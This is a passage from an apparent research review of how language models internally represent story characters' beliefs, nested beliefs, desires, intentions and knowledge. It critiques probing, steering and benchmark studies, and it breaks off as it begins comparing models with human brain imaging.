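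*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that tuning does reorganise how models represent truth. Tuning moved the representation of sycophantic falsehoods, which tell users what they want to hear, away from those of other falsehoods. Both findings could be right if tuning mostly preserves how a model represents plain facts but changes how it represents claims its user believes. We can't predict from either finding how tuning affects the representation of a story character's belief.

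Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, compared a theory-of-mind direction with a safety direction in base and tuned Llama-3-8B. Averaged over layers, the similarity between the two directions hardly changed with tuning. The theory-of-mind direction may still have changed, since both directions could have moved together. The average can also miss changes in single layers, such as layer 32, where the angle between the directions narrowed from 85 to 77 degrees.

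Wang and colleagues found belief heads in Pythia-1B during pretraining, so some of the components that models use to represent beliefs evidently form before any tuning. The divergence heads that Sahin and colleagues describe could have formed during pretraining or tuning, because both of the models they studied were instruction-tuned.

The effect of tuning on behaviour depends on the measure. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2 chat models tended to be worse than base models at predicting another agent's behaviour but better at responding to it.

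### Between 3 and 7 billion parameters

Steele and colleagues found that performance improved sharply with size. On their texts about who saw the cup being painted, three models of about 3 billion parameters failed, while three 7-billion-parameter models succeeded regardless of the order of events. Qwen2.5-3B's answers depended on the order, Pythia-2.8b relied on the last color mentioned, and Falcon3-3B was unreliable. Only Qwen was tested at both sizes, so for the other families the change could reflect other differences between the models rather than size.

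The change also depends on how researchers put the question.

| Task | Model | Examples in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer Carol's belief from what she saw | Qwen2.5-3B | None | 87%, but depends strongly on order |
| Infer Carol's belief from what she saw | Qwen2.5-3B | Four | 87% in either order |
| Keep a stated belief apart from the facts | Qwen2.5-3B | Four | Depends on order |
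| Keep a stated belief apart from the facts | Qwen2.5-7B | Four | About 95% |

The 3B model could infer a belief from what Carol saw, but it needed examples to do this reliably. Examples did not help it distinguish a belief from a conflicting fact. 7B is only a rough threshold for this second ability, because Qwen2.5-7B met the researchers' accuracy requirements on one of five samples of texts, while the 14B model met them on all five.

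Instruction tuning can have much the same effect as a better prompt. When asked what one character thinks another believes, the base Qwen2.5-7B model was right 9% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 94%. Adding examples to the prompt raised the base model's accuracy only to 11%, but it reached 99% when the prompt led it through two steps, first the second character's belief and then the first character's view of that belief. The base model could evidently combine the two steps when prompted, and tuning made it do so without the prompt.

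The activations also suggest that tuned Qwen2.5-7B uses a mechanism it had before tuning. The directions that encode the color in the tuned model match the base model's about as closely as directions from repeated fits on a single model match each other.

Tuning may still have changed how Qwen represents derived beliefs. In the tuned model, directions fitted on derived beliefs still controlled asserted ones, but directions fitted on asserted beliefs controlled derived ones much less than in the base models. Steele and colleagues suggest that both kinds of belief share a core, and that tuning enlarged an extra component used only for derived beliefs. Directions fitted on derived beliefs would include the core and so also control asserted beliefs, while those fitted on asserted beliefs would miss the extra component and move derived answers only part of the way.

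The tuned OLMo-2-7B showed no such asymmetry. The paper reports no matching figures for the base version, so the effect of tuning on that model is unknown.

### Answers from 41 open-weight models

The behavioural study by Trott and colleagues covers far more models. They used 192 passages in which one character moves an object while another is either present or away. They also varied which location comes first and which comes last, so a preference for either position can't explain the results. For each passage they calculated

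log odds = ln P(old location) − ln P(new location)

The model is right if this number is positive when the character missed the move and negative when she saw it.

Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to what the character knew. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best model, OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. After accounting for size, neither instruction tuning nor the amount of pretraining text predicted accuracy.

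At that rate, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters would add only about 3 points, far less than the change Steele's group found. The tasks differ, since Steele's texts state whom Carol sees, while these passages leave the reader to infer it from who is in the room. Averaging over many models can also smooth out a sharp change that occurs at a different size in each family. Larger models did not always score higher. OLMo 2 13B beat the 32B version, and none of the larger models in a follow-up test, including several with 70 billion parameters or more, scored above 73.4%.

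The lack of a tuning effect doesn't contradict the probing gains, because Trott and colleagues measured answers rather than activations, and their regression compared all the models together instead of pairing each tuned model with its own base version. Prompt format made only a small difference. Asking a question instead of giving the model a sentence to complete raised the average score of 21 tuned models from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve.

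### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. A search of recent papers found no study of how such a model internally represents a character's belief. The closest work, *Reasoning Theater*, decodes the model's own upcoming answer. Linear probes did little better than chance on that task, while attention probes succeeded. A belief study that applied a linear probe to only one token might therefore miss information spread across the reasoning.

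*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* examines attention patterns in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason about theory-of-mind questions. It reports that their reasoning relied more on key events in the story than on superficial cues, but this finding doesn't show how the models represent beliefs.

Written reasoning also changes what a probe measures. Once a model has written "Noor missed the swap, so she still expects oat milk", Noor's belief is stated in the text, and the model can copy it instead of deriving it. To find out whether the model inferred the belief earlier, researchers would have to probe the model at the end of the story, before the reasoning begins. Qwen3 models would suit this experiment because the same weights can answer with or without reasoning.

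The behaviour of these models does not support a simple prediction. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B in thinking and non-thinking modes on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| HiToM (nested beliefs) | 55.8% | 48.1% |
| ToMATO (conversations) | 70.5% | 64.8% |
| ToMBench (many mental states) | 67.4% | 72.9% |

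On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 also fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning can harm performance on difficult theory-of-mind tasks, but they capped outputs at 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the limit. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens in English, so some of them may be answers that the limit cut off. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose to 70.6%, which is consistent with unfinished answers being part of the problem.

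### Carrying the results to frontier systems

In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues wrote that frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but remain sensitive to simple changes. This is compatible with the mechanisms found in Llama and Qwen, but a different mechanism could produce the same scores. Trends with size don't show which mechanism these models use, because companies often don't publish the size of their strongest models, and a curve through three models from 2023 can't account for later changes in training.

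Broad findings are the most likely to carry over to stronger models. Steele's group found a shared value slot in three model families, and Prakash et al. found lookbacks in models of up to 405 billion parameters, so it is reasonable to look for both first. Layer numbers, individual heads and fitted directions are much less likely to carry over, because they already vary among the models studied. Researchers could narrow the gap in evidence by studying representations of characters' beliefs in large open-weight reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose activations others have already probed.

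## Testing for beliefs about beliefs

Anna and Ben put their keys in a drawer, and Ben goes outside. Anna then moves the keys to a shelf. Ben watches her through the window, but she does not notice him. Both now know where the keys are, but Anna wrongly thinks Ben would look in the drawer.

A belief about the keys is first-order, and a belief about someone's belief about the keys is second-order. Each further layer raises the order by one, and researchers call every belief above the first order higher-order. The table covers the case where Ben realises Anna has not noticed him.

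| View | Order | Where the keys are |
|---|---|---|
| Ben thinks | First | Shelf |
| Anna thinks | First | Shelf |
| Ben thinks Anna thinks | Second | Shelf |
| Anna thinks Ben thinks | Second | Drawer |
| Ben thinks Anna thinks Ben thinks | Third | Drawer |

*Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (2023) uses a similar story, in which one agent discovers a ball's new location without the other knowing. In such stories, what Anna thinks Ben thinks differs from the truth and from what either of them believes, so a model can't answer correctly by giving one of those instead.

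### Three possible mechanisms

A language model could represent beliefs about beliefs by keeping a separate store for each level of nesting, applying one mechanism repeatedly, or using a shortcut that skips levels. Engineers have built systems that work in each of these ways, but those systems don't show what a language model does on its own.

*BeliefNest* (2025) describes a system that runs one simulator for what an observer believes and a separate one for what the observer thinks Sally believes. The equivalent in a language model would be a set of activations used only to represent what Anna thinks Ben thinks.

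The method in *Mind the Perspective* (2026) applies one step repeatedly. It selects the events Anna knows about, then selects from those the ones she thinks Ben knows about. A language model could do this by using the same attention heads twice.

TimeToM, an older method that *Mind the Perspective* discusses, finds the periods that both characters have access to and answers a first-order question about those periods. A cruder shortcut is to ignore "Anna thinks" and report what Ben believes. This gives the wrong answer in the story about the keys, but the right answer whenever Anna is correct about what Ben believes.

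### A shared slot and a separate router

Steele and colleagues tested nested beliefs with texts such as "Ben thinks the cup is blue. Anna knows the cup is actually red." The model completes "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is", and the correct answer is blue. For first-order beliefs, they had found a shared slot that carries the color and a router that selects whose view to report.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also used the slot for second-order beliefs (beliefs about beliefs). Directions fitted on first-order questions controlled second-order answers at 0.90 of their full range, and directions fitted on second-order questions controlled first-order answers at 1.00. Random directions had no effect. The researchers conclude that the model applies the same mechanism recursively.

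The result is evidence against a separate store of colors for each level. But it doesn't show recursion, because Ben himself also believes the color is blue. A model that ignored "Anna thinks" would answer correctly from the same slot, and the transfer would be just as strong.

The router experiment used better texts for this purpose, describing a deception and naming three colors so that the nested belief differed from the first-order one. In the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, with examples in the prompt, the researchers found a router for the nested question that was different from the first-order router. Neither router had any effect when they substituted it for the other. The model was therefore not simply treating the nested question as a first-order one.

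A distinct router could belong to a separate system for second-order beliefs, but it could also be the extra step in a repeated process. The fitting procedure picks out whatever separates the nested question from the simple one, so it may find only the added layer and miss a part both questions share. Steele and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their companion paper and leave open whether such routers are built from simpler ones. They also found a shared slot and distinct routers for a painting inside a belief, in three model families. That makes the pattern more general, but it doesn't test beliefs about another agent's beliefs.

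The evidence on second-order belief comes from two models, one for the slot and the other for the router. The results also depend on the prompt format. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered second-order questions reliably in a chat format but was near chance when it had to complete plain text. Larger base models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also failed the plain-text version.

Changing the story can affect accuracy as much as changing the format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on the cup texts but only 57% to 65% on stories about an object that someone had moved. Its accuracy on the moved-object stories differed by 60 to 70 percentage points depending on which location the text mentioned first. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 97% on the same stories, and the order had little effect.

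### Many layers, few events

A question with several layers of belief doesn't always require a model to reason about each one. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called effective order, which counts the separate events that determine the answer at each layer.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla are in a room with the keys:

1. All three see the keys go into a drawer, and Carla leaves.
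2. Anna and Ben move the keys to a shelf together, and Ben leaves.
3. Anna moves the keys to a bag.

The question is where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks the keys are. We can find its effective order by identifying the latest event that settles each layer, one layer at a time.

| Part of the question | Latest relevant event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anna thinks | 3 | Bag |
| Anna thinks Ben thinks | 2 | Shelf |
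| Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks | 1 | Drawer |

If s₁ to s_k are the events for the k parts, the effective order is

r = number of different events among s₁, …, s_k

Here r is 3, the maximum for a question with three layers. If all three people had stayed to watch the keys go into the bag, that one event would settle every part of the question and r would be 1, even though the wording would be the same.

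Even a question with full effective order can have a shortcut. Carla thinks the keys are in the drawer, so a model that reported only her belief would answer correctly. If she had secretly watched the last move, she would think they were in the bag, but Anna would still think that Ben thinks Carla would look in the drawer.

A study by You and colleagues found that, among the deepest questions in three existing benchmarks, only 36.2% in ToMi, 6.6% in ExploreToM and 2.5% in HiToM had full effective order. HiToM's fourth-order questions had an average effective order of 2.07. For 85% of those questions, the correct answer was also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a model can follow several layers of belief.

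The researchers then wrote HopToM, a benchmark of 1,000 questions of full effective order, with 200 at each order from first to fifth. In September 2026, they tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on it. Without extended reasoning, the models' average accuracy fell from 73.5% at first order to 20.0% at fourth order. With reasoning, their fourth-order accuracy was 60.5%, so having to answer immediately accounts for much of the difficulty.

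The answer format also greatly affected one model's score. On the 900 questions about the prose versions of the stories, which include some easier controls, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.0% when it wrote its own answers and 92.4% when it chose from seven options. The size of the gain suggests that the open-ended score understates what this model can work out, although the options may let a model eliminate wrong answers. The other three models' scores changed by ten points or less.

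Human participants also struggled. Twenty people who could not reread the stories answered 6.7% of the fourth-order questions correctly, compared with 41.7% of fourth-order controls that allowed a simpler solution. The comparison is rough because the test used only three stories and relied heavily on memory, but it shows how much a shortcut can raise a score.

### Which part of the story determines the answer

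*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents formed accurate beliefs at every recursive level, but the researchers could not examine how they did so. You et al. looked inside two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning turned off.

Researchers blocked attention from the question and answer tokens to the story, one paragraph at a time. For correct answers, hiding the paragraph with the event that settles the whole question lowered the log-probability of the answer by 16.7 in Gemma and 12.1 in Qwen3. A drop of 12 makes an answer about 160,000 times less likely. Hiding a paragraph that settles only a shorter part of the question lowered the log-probability by 0.5 or less.

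Many wrong answers were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. At fourth order, these made up 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen3's. In most such errors at any order, the answer depended mainly on the paragraph for the shorter version, and hiding the paragraph for the full question had almost no effect. This is direct evidence that models sometimes skip levels. On questions where the researchers found none of the shortcuts they checked for, both models scored only 10%.

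It is harder to tell what happens when the models answer correctly. Hiding the other paragraphs has little effect, but this doesn't rule out a step-by-step process. Those paragraphs describe events that at least one person in the chain missed, so hiding them removes a competing answer, and even a model that tracked every layer would perform almost as well without them.

The researchers also patched activations between third-order questions that differed in one name. Information about each name moved to the final token at similar layers for all three positions, with little sign of passing through the other names. This is evidence against the model working out Anna's view at one name and passing the result to the next. It doesn't rule out the model taking several steps at the final token, and You and colleagues say that the models may still form intermediate nested representations.

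Other internal evidence on nested beliefs is sparse. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* reports that steering attention heads improved two video models' answers to questions about second-order beliefs. The share of cases in which a model got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right rose from 0.2% to 10.2% in LLaVA-Next-Video and from 15.4% to 24.2% in Qwen2-VL. Independent guesses would get both right 25% of the time, so these gains are poor evidence that the models can represent second-order beliefs.

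### Small networks trained only on first-order belief

A language model has read many sentences about what one person thinks another thinks, so researchers can't easily tell whether it learned nested beliefs separately from first-order ones. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (Wang and Wang, 2025) avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch. Each network learned from about a million artificial Sally-Anne stories with only first-order questions, then answered second- and third-order questions about similar stories.

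The main network had about 370 million parameters and answered nearly all first-order questions correctly. Its accuracy on second-order questions ranged from 56% to 79% across six levels of difficulty, compared with 33% for guessing randomly among the three containers. Wang and Wang conclude that neural networks can generalise spontaneously from first-order to higher-order theory of mind.

A 33% baseline is too low because of the rule that generates the answers. For "Where does Anna think Ben thinks the object is?", the correct answer is where Ben thinks it is if Anna was still in the room when he left, and where Anna thinks it is otherwise. A network could therefore get the second case right by ignoring Ben and answering the first-order question about Anna, which it has already learned.

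The published design is enough to calculate how well this shortcut would do, assuming the questions sample pairs of characters evenly. Let e be the share of questions for which Anna saw Ben leave, and q the number of containers. The shortcut is right whenever she did not see him leave, and by coincidence in 1/q of the remaining cases:

accuracy = (1 − e) + e/q

In the easiest setting, with four characters and three containers, e is 1/3, the shortcut would score 78%, and the network scored 79%. In the five harder settings with three containers, the shortcut would score 73% to 84%, while the network scored 56% to 70%. The scores therefore don't show that the network learned to nest beliefs. The largest network, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored above 80%, but the shortcut would score close to that in several settings.

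The study also measured only the networks' answers, so it can't show what they represent internally. Their vocabulary and stories were far narrower than a language model's. A clear success would show that first-order training can be enough for a transformer to handle nested beliefs, but not that Llama or Qwen learned to handle them that way.

### Separating the three accounts

A better test needs a story in which every likely shortcut gives a different wrong answer. For example, Anna and Ben put the keys in a drawer together. Later, Ben moves them to a shelf, and Anna secretly watches. A neighbour then privately tells Ben that the keys are in a bag and Anna that they are on a hook. In fact, they are on a table.

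The correct answer is "shelf", because that is where Anna thinks Ben thinks the keys are. An answer of "bag" would mean that the model gave Ben's own belief, "hook" Anna's belief, "table" the keys' actual location, and "drawer" the last location that Anna and Ben both openly knew about. If the model consistently answers "shelf", researchers can use two interventions to test whether it stores each level of belief separately or applies the same mechanism repeatedly.

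The first test is to remove the router that selects Ben's belief in first-order questions. If the model has a separate system for nested beliefs, it should still answer "shelf" to the nested question. If it reuses the first-order mechanism, it should get the nested question wrong too, but still answer correctly when asked where the keys really are.

The second is to look for an intermediate result. Researchers would write another story with different locations, in which Anna does not see Ben move the keys. They would copy activations from the question in that story into the run on the original story, one token and layer at a time, much as Prakash et al. did to trace lookbacks. If some of these activations encode only which events Anna knows about, the model should answer "drawer", which is not the answer to either question. The other story should mention its locations in a different order,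 so that copying a pointer to "the first location" would not produce the same result.

| | Separate stores | One mechanism repeated | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Shelf | Shelf | Drawer, bag, hook or table |
| Without the first-order router for Ben | Shelf | Nested answer fails | Depends on the shortcut |
| With Anna's knowledge from the other story | Shelf, or a location from the other story | Drawer at some layers | No consistent switch from shelf to drawer |

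These interventions require a model that usually answers "shelf" without help. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B may not qualify, given their 10% accuracy on questions without shortcuts, so researchers would probably have to start with shorter second-order stories or a stronger open-weight model.

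## Testing for desires, intentions and knowledge

Besides having a belief about the milk, Noor wants to serve what the customer ordered, intends to pour from the pitcher, and may or may not know about the swap. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge as separate parts of theory of mind, along with percepts, emotions and non-literal language. A model could represent one of these without the others, so each needs its own test.

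### Labels for the Noor story

A desire is neither true nor false, so researchers can't test for it by comparing it with the facts. When the coworker swaps the milk, Noor's desire to use oat milk goes unmet, but it doesn't become mistaken. *Large Language Models as Theory of Mind Aware Generative Agents* (2025) defines an intention as a desire to which the agent has to some extent committed, so a test for intentions should involve what the character does later. Knowledge requires more than belief, because Noor knows what is in the pitcher only if she is right about it and had some way of finding out.

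| State | Statement | She sees the swap | She misses it | Cue that could stand in for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk | False | True | "Sees" or "does not see" |
| Knowledge | Noor knows the pitcher contains oat milk | False | False | The true contents, or the verb "knows" |
| Desire | Noor wants to use oat milk | True | True | The milk named in the order |
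| Intention | Noor is going to pour from this pitcher | Probably false | True | Her last action, or the usual next step |

The desire label is the same in both versions, so they can't be used to train a probe for desire. Researchers would need to add versions in which the customer orders almond milk, but a probe could then succeed by detecting which milk the customer named.

No score on these stories could show that a model represents what Noor knows, because a probe could get every case right from two simpler cues. If s is whether Noor saw the swap and o is whether the statement is true, each coded as +1 or −1, she knows the statement only when both are +1. The linear rule s + o − 1 > 0 gets all four cases right, so a probe with access to just those two cues could score 100% on knowledge, compared with at most 75% on belief. Even a probe that always output "false" would score 75% on knowledge.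 A better story would have Noor miss the swap but misremember the order, so that she believes the pitcher contains almond milk and is right only by luck.

### Reading priorities from a negotiation

*Beyond Words* (Jafari, Hua and colleagues, 2025) looked for representations of other agents' desires, beliefs and intentions in Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In one of its datasets, CaSiNo, two people negotiate over food, water and firewood for a camping trip. The task is to recover how each person ranks the three items.

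They compared a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token with LatentQA, which trains a second language model to answer questions about the dialogue from the first model's activations at every token. The table gives the results for the 8B model on 100 test dialogues.

| Layer | Linear probe, each person | Linear probe, both right | LatentQA, each person | LatentQA, both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
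| 5 | 12%, 21% | 3% | 63%, 55% | 31% |
| 15 | 10%, 23% | 2% | 62%, 70% | 46% |
| 25 | 18%, 28% | 4% | 43%, 28% | 12% |

Three items can be ranked in six ways, so random guessing would get one person's ranking right 17% of the time and both people's rankings right 3% of the time. The linear probes did little better than chance. Jafari and colleagues infer that a single activation vector doesn't hold enough information to reconstruct a speaker's mental state. But LatentQA's decoder may be working out the rankings itself.

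Low LatentQA scores are also hard to interpret. With activations from layer 3 of the 1B model, the decoder got no rankings right. Random guessing would have got some right, so the decoder probably wasn't producing valid answers.

LatentQA did much better at recovering the prices that buyers and sellers had in mind in Craigslist negotiations, with R² values up to 0.98. But the items ranged from bicycles to houses, so a decoder could get a high R² just by picking up the prices in the text.

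To compare the three mental states, the researchers used NegotiationToM, which labels them for each utterance. They read activations only from layer 15, so there is no breakdown by both state and layer. These are the scores for the 8B model:

| Method | Desire | Belief | Intention | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA on activations | 38.4% | 38.1% | 66.0% | 15.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the dialogues | 50.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 17.7% |
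| Step-by-step prompting | 35.9% | 17.6% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

Intention may look easiest because it is scored by F1, which gives partial credit when an utterance has several intentions, while desire and belief answers must match exactly. People got all three right 43.8% of the time, so some of the labels are probably ambiguous.

"Belief" here means what one negotiator thinks the other wants. In both worked examples that Jafari and colleagues print, each person's belief labels match the other's desire labels exactly. A decoder could therefore answer the belief questions by decoding the other person's desires, which would explain why the first two methods score almost the same on belief and desire questions. The labels would differ if one negotiator lied about needing firewood and the other believed it.

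### Changing the replies

The researchers then adjusted the model until the decoder gave a chosen answer, such as that water was a high priority for the speaker. They had the adjusted and original models write the speaker's next line, and three other language models judged which line was closer to what the person had written. The adjusted version won 67% of the decided comparisons for the 3B model and 63% for the 8B model, according to the paper's discussion. The abstract reverses these two figures.

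The adjustment had some effect, because the adjusted model would otherwise have won about half the time. But the intention label comes from the human reply, so the adjustment gave the model a hint about the text it had to match. Pushing the model towards "water" could also produce wins by making it mention water more often, regardless of who wanted it. In one example, the original model's reply describes a digital assistant with no physical needs, while the adjusted model's reply reads like a camper's. Some of the wins may therefore come from staying in character. Pushing the model to show empathy also sometimes produced replies that ignored the conversation.

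### How CoSToM works

Li and colleagues built CoSToM to improve how models handle beliefs, desires and intentions in negotiation and persuasion. First, a frozen second copy of the model answers questions using the activations from one layer of the first copy. They call this causal tracing, a term that usually means restoring a model's original activations in a disrupted run to see which ones bring back the answer. Their version shows which layers the second copy can read, but not whether the first copy depends on those layers.

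Activations from the early layers gave the best results, but these were hardly better than the results from the text alone. Llama-3-8B identified the two negotiators' desires 40% and 45% of the time when it read the dialogue normally, and 37% and 35% of the time from layer 0 activations.

Li and colleagues also report that mental states emerge in stages, with belief peaking at layer 2, desire at layer 4 and intention at layer 6. This pattern comes from one role, the persuader, in one model, and each peak is only about a point above the next-best layer. For the person being persuaded, all three peak at layer 0. Intention was the hardest state to decode in the negotiations but the easiest for the person being persuaded, where it scored 88%.

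The second step is training. The first copy, or encoder, processes the dialogue, and the frozen copy, or decoder, answers a question from the encoder's activations h at layer ℓ. The loss is

L = −log P(correct label | h at layer ℓ, question)

Training passes the error signal back through the decoder but leaves the decoder's weights unchanged. It updates only the LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the encoder's layers up to ℓ. The encoder thus learns to produce activations from which the decoder can give the right label.

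Accuracy rose sharply. For one negotiator's desires, it went from 2% to 51% at layer 24 of Llama-3-8B. For the persuader's desires, it went from 51% to 99% at layer 2. The replies improved as well. Human judges scored Llama's negotiation replies from 0 to 1:

| Version | Mental-state reasoning | Coherence | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.165 | 0.430 | 0.460 |
| Adapters in the encoder's early layers and all decoder layers | 0.310 | 0.535 | 0.560 |
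| CoSToM | 0.485 | 0.580 | 0.595 |

The largest gain is in mental-state reasoning, but part of it may be a change in vocabulary, because the scoring guide gives full marks only for explicit phrases such as "You believe that..." and zero for replies without psychological language. CoSToM's lead over the broader tuning is small on the other two measures, and it disappeared when GPT-5.1 was the judge.

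### Did training reveal a representation or create one?

The adapters learn from the correct labels, so high accuracy doesn't show that the original model represented those mental states. The jump to 99% at layer 2 is a good reason for doubt, because an encoder has done very little processing by then. Unmodified Qwen2.5-7B also scored 98% on the persuader's desires from the text alone. Llama may mainly have needed to learn which answer the benchmark counts as correct.

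The 2% at layer 24 doesn't show that the information was missing before training, either, since training may only have made it readable.

Researchers could test this by repeating the training with arbitrary labels, such as a made-up category for each combination of items mentioned. If the adapters learned those labels equally well, the method could evidently write new information into the activations. Researchers could also train only on desires and see whether the decoding of beliefs and intentions improved too. They should also test the adapters on a different kind of dialogue, because Li and colleagues trained and tested on separate parts of the same benchmarks.

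### What a message's sender wants

The best-controlled evidence on desires covers only what kind of reply someone wants. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote messages in which someone shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Both versions end with identical words, and only the preceding text reveals what the sender wants. Kwon calls this communicative intent, but in this report's terms it is a desire about the reply.

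A linear probe on Qwen2.5-3B identified the sender's wish with 74% accuracy at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24, on phrasings absent from its training data. A classifier based on word counts scored 48%. In a harder version, the sender never states the wish but mentions that the object is a birthday present or is going in a portfolio. Accuracy on this version was 87% to 95% across six models, compared with 65% for word counts.

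Without steering, Qwen respected the wish for recognition in only 65% of its replies and offered unwanted feedback in the rest. Steering raised that share to 98%. Kwon steered with the probe's weights at layer 30 because the average difference between the two kinds of message didn't work as a steering direction at layer 24. Three of the six models showed a clear gap between representing the wish and acting on it.

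Steering strong enough to close the gap could also override an explicit request for feedback. The direction may therefore push the model towards praise whatever the sender wants, much as some belief vectors favour the start of a story. A message describing two people, one who wants praise and one who wants criticism, would test whether the model attaches each wish to the right person.

### Plans and opponents

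Researchers can also use games to study what a model expects someone else to do. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) probed Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20B while they played against others. Linear probes estimated the opponent's strategy more accurately than the models did when asked. But the opponent chose between two actions with fixed probabilities, and a linear predictor using only the game's history was nearly as accurate as the probe. The probe may therefore have detected little more than how often the opponent had chosen each action.

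The opponent's type is more informative, because in some games the types differed in their payoffs, and so in what they wanted. The predictor based on the history stayed near chance at identifying the type, which suggests that the models had computed something new. Steering moved play in the intended direction in about 70% of trials in the repeated games, but was near chance in poker. These results don't show that the models represented an intention, because an opponent with fixed probabilities never commits to a plan.

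### Knowledge and ignorance

CausalToM, the dataset that Prakash et al. used to trace lookbacks, may be a better test of knowledge than of belief, because its characters are never mistaken. Swapping the information about who could observe whom changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. This is causal evidence that the model uses that information, but it doesn't distinguish knowledge from a belief that happens to be true.

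A probe trained to separate knowledge from belief by the obvious comparison, "Anna knows" with "Anna thinks", might detect only a hint that the belief is false. Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" itself pushes answers towards a false belief. A likely reason is that people tend to say "knows" when they accept a belief as true, so "thinks" suggests that it is false. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) even changed false-belief answers by steering with a vector for "think".

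A safer test would keep the wording of the question fixed and vary the character's access to the facts. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) has suitable material, because it tests separately whether a character could hear, understand, see or receive something. For example, if a character hears a conversation in a language she doesn't speak, a probe for knowledge should give a different result from a probe for hearing. So far these tests have measured only models' answers.

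### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It lets researchers look for features that respond to a concept without first choosing labels for a probe. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a feature may correspond to a concept, a whole proposition or an attitude such as a goal. A feature that is active whenever a text mentions wanting would represent the concept of desire, but it wouldn't show that the model represents Noor as wanting oat milk.

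The published features don't reach that level of detail. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found 4,435 features in three models that were more active in story-like texts. Of the features that had a description, they assigned 1,666 to agency. Removing the story-related features worsened the models' predictions more on narrative text than on other text. But agency here means how prominent the agents in a text are, and one of the "agency" features is described as "punctuation marks and sentence endings". Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists a Llama-3.1-8B feature labelled "theory of mind", but a language model generated that label and the entry shows no causal test.

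*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) reports that removing or patching sparse features changes which emotion a model infers. A search of recent papers found no comparable experiment on a character's desires, intentions or knowledge.

### Comparing the evidence

| State | Decoding | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Linear probes work on new stories, but only just beat the two-cue baseline | Patching changes answers in ways that researchers predicted |
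| Desire | Strong for a sender's wish, near guessing for linear probes in negotiations | Steering makes replies respect a sender's wish |
| Intention | Trained decoders identify the purpose of an utterance | Adjustments change the speaker's own reply |
| Knowledge and ignorance | No dedicated probe | Swapping visibility information changes "unknown" to an answer |

Researchers have decoded the intentions of agents other than the speaker whose line the model is writing, but they haven't intervened on them. The same is true of the other negotiator's desires, because Jafari and colleagues altered only the speaker's states, and CoSToM's training doesn't isolate a single state. Kwon's sender is the one exception for desire. For knowledge, there is an intervention but no probe designed to separate it from true belief.

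The routers that Steele and colleagues found suggest a test for desire. These routers covered nine kinds of context, including beliefs and dreams, but not wanting, intending or knowing. A text could describe a red cup that Anna believes is blue and wants to be green. If researchers could switch the model's answer from "blue" to "green" without copying in a color, the model would have a separate way of selecting what she wants.

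To test for intentions, researchers could use the criteria that *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) applies to models' own goals. A goal must form before the action, allow different ways of achieving it and last until the action is complete. Suppose Noor decides to make the drink with oat milk, then finds the pitcher empty and has to open a carton. The activations that encode her plan should stay much the same when she switches from the pitcher to the carton. Replacing them with activations from a story in which she plans to use almond milk should change which carton the model predicts she will open.

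## Comparing language models with the human brain

Neuroscientists study theory of mind in people using many of the comparisons that researchers now use on language models, such as comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. When the results look alike, three claims are easy to confuse: that similar information can be decoded from brains and models, that both have parts specialised for beliefs, and that both work out beliefs in the same way. None of these claims follows from the others. For example, a brain and a model could both contain information about what someone believes but have worked it out differently.

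### Brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing many thousands of neurons.

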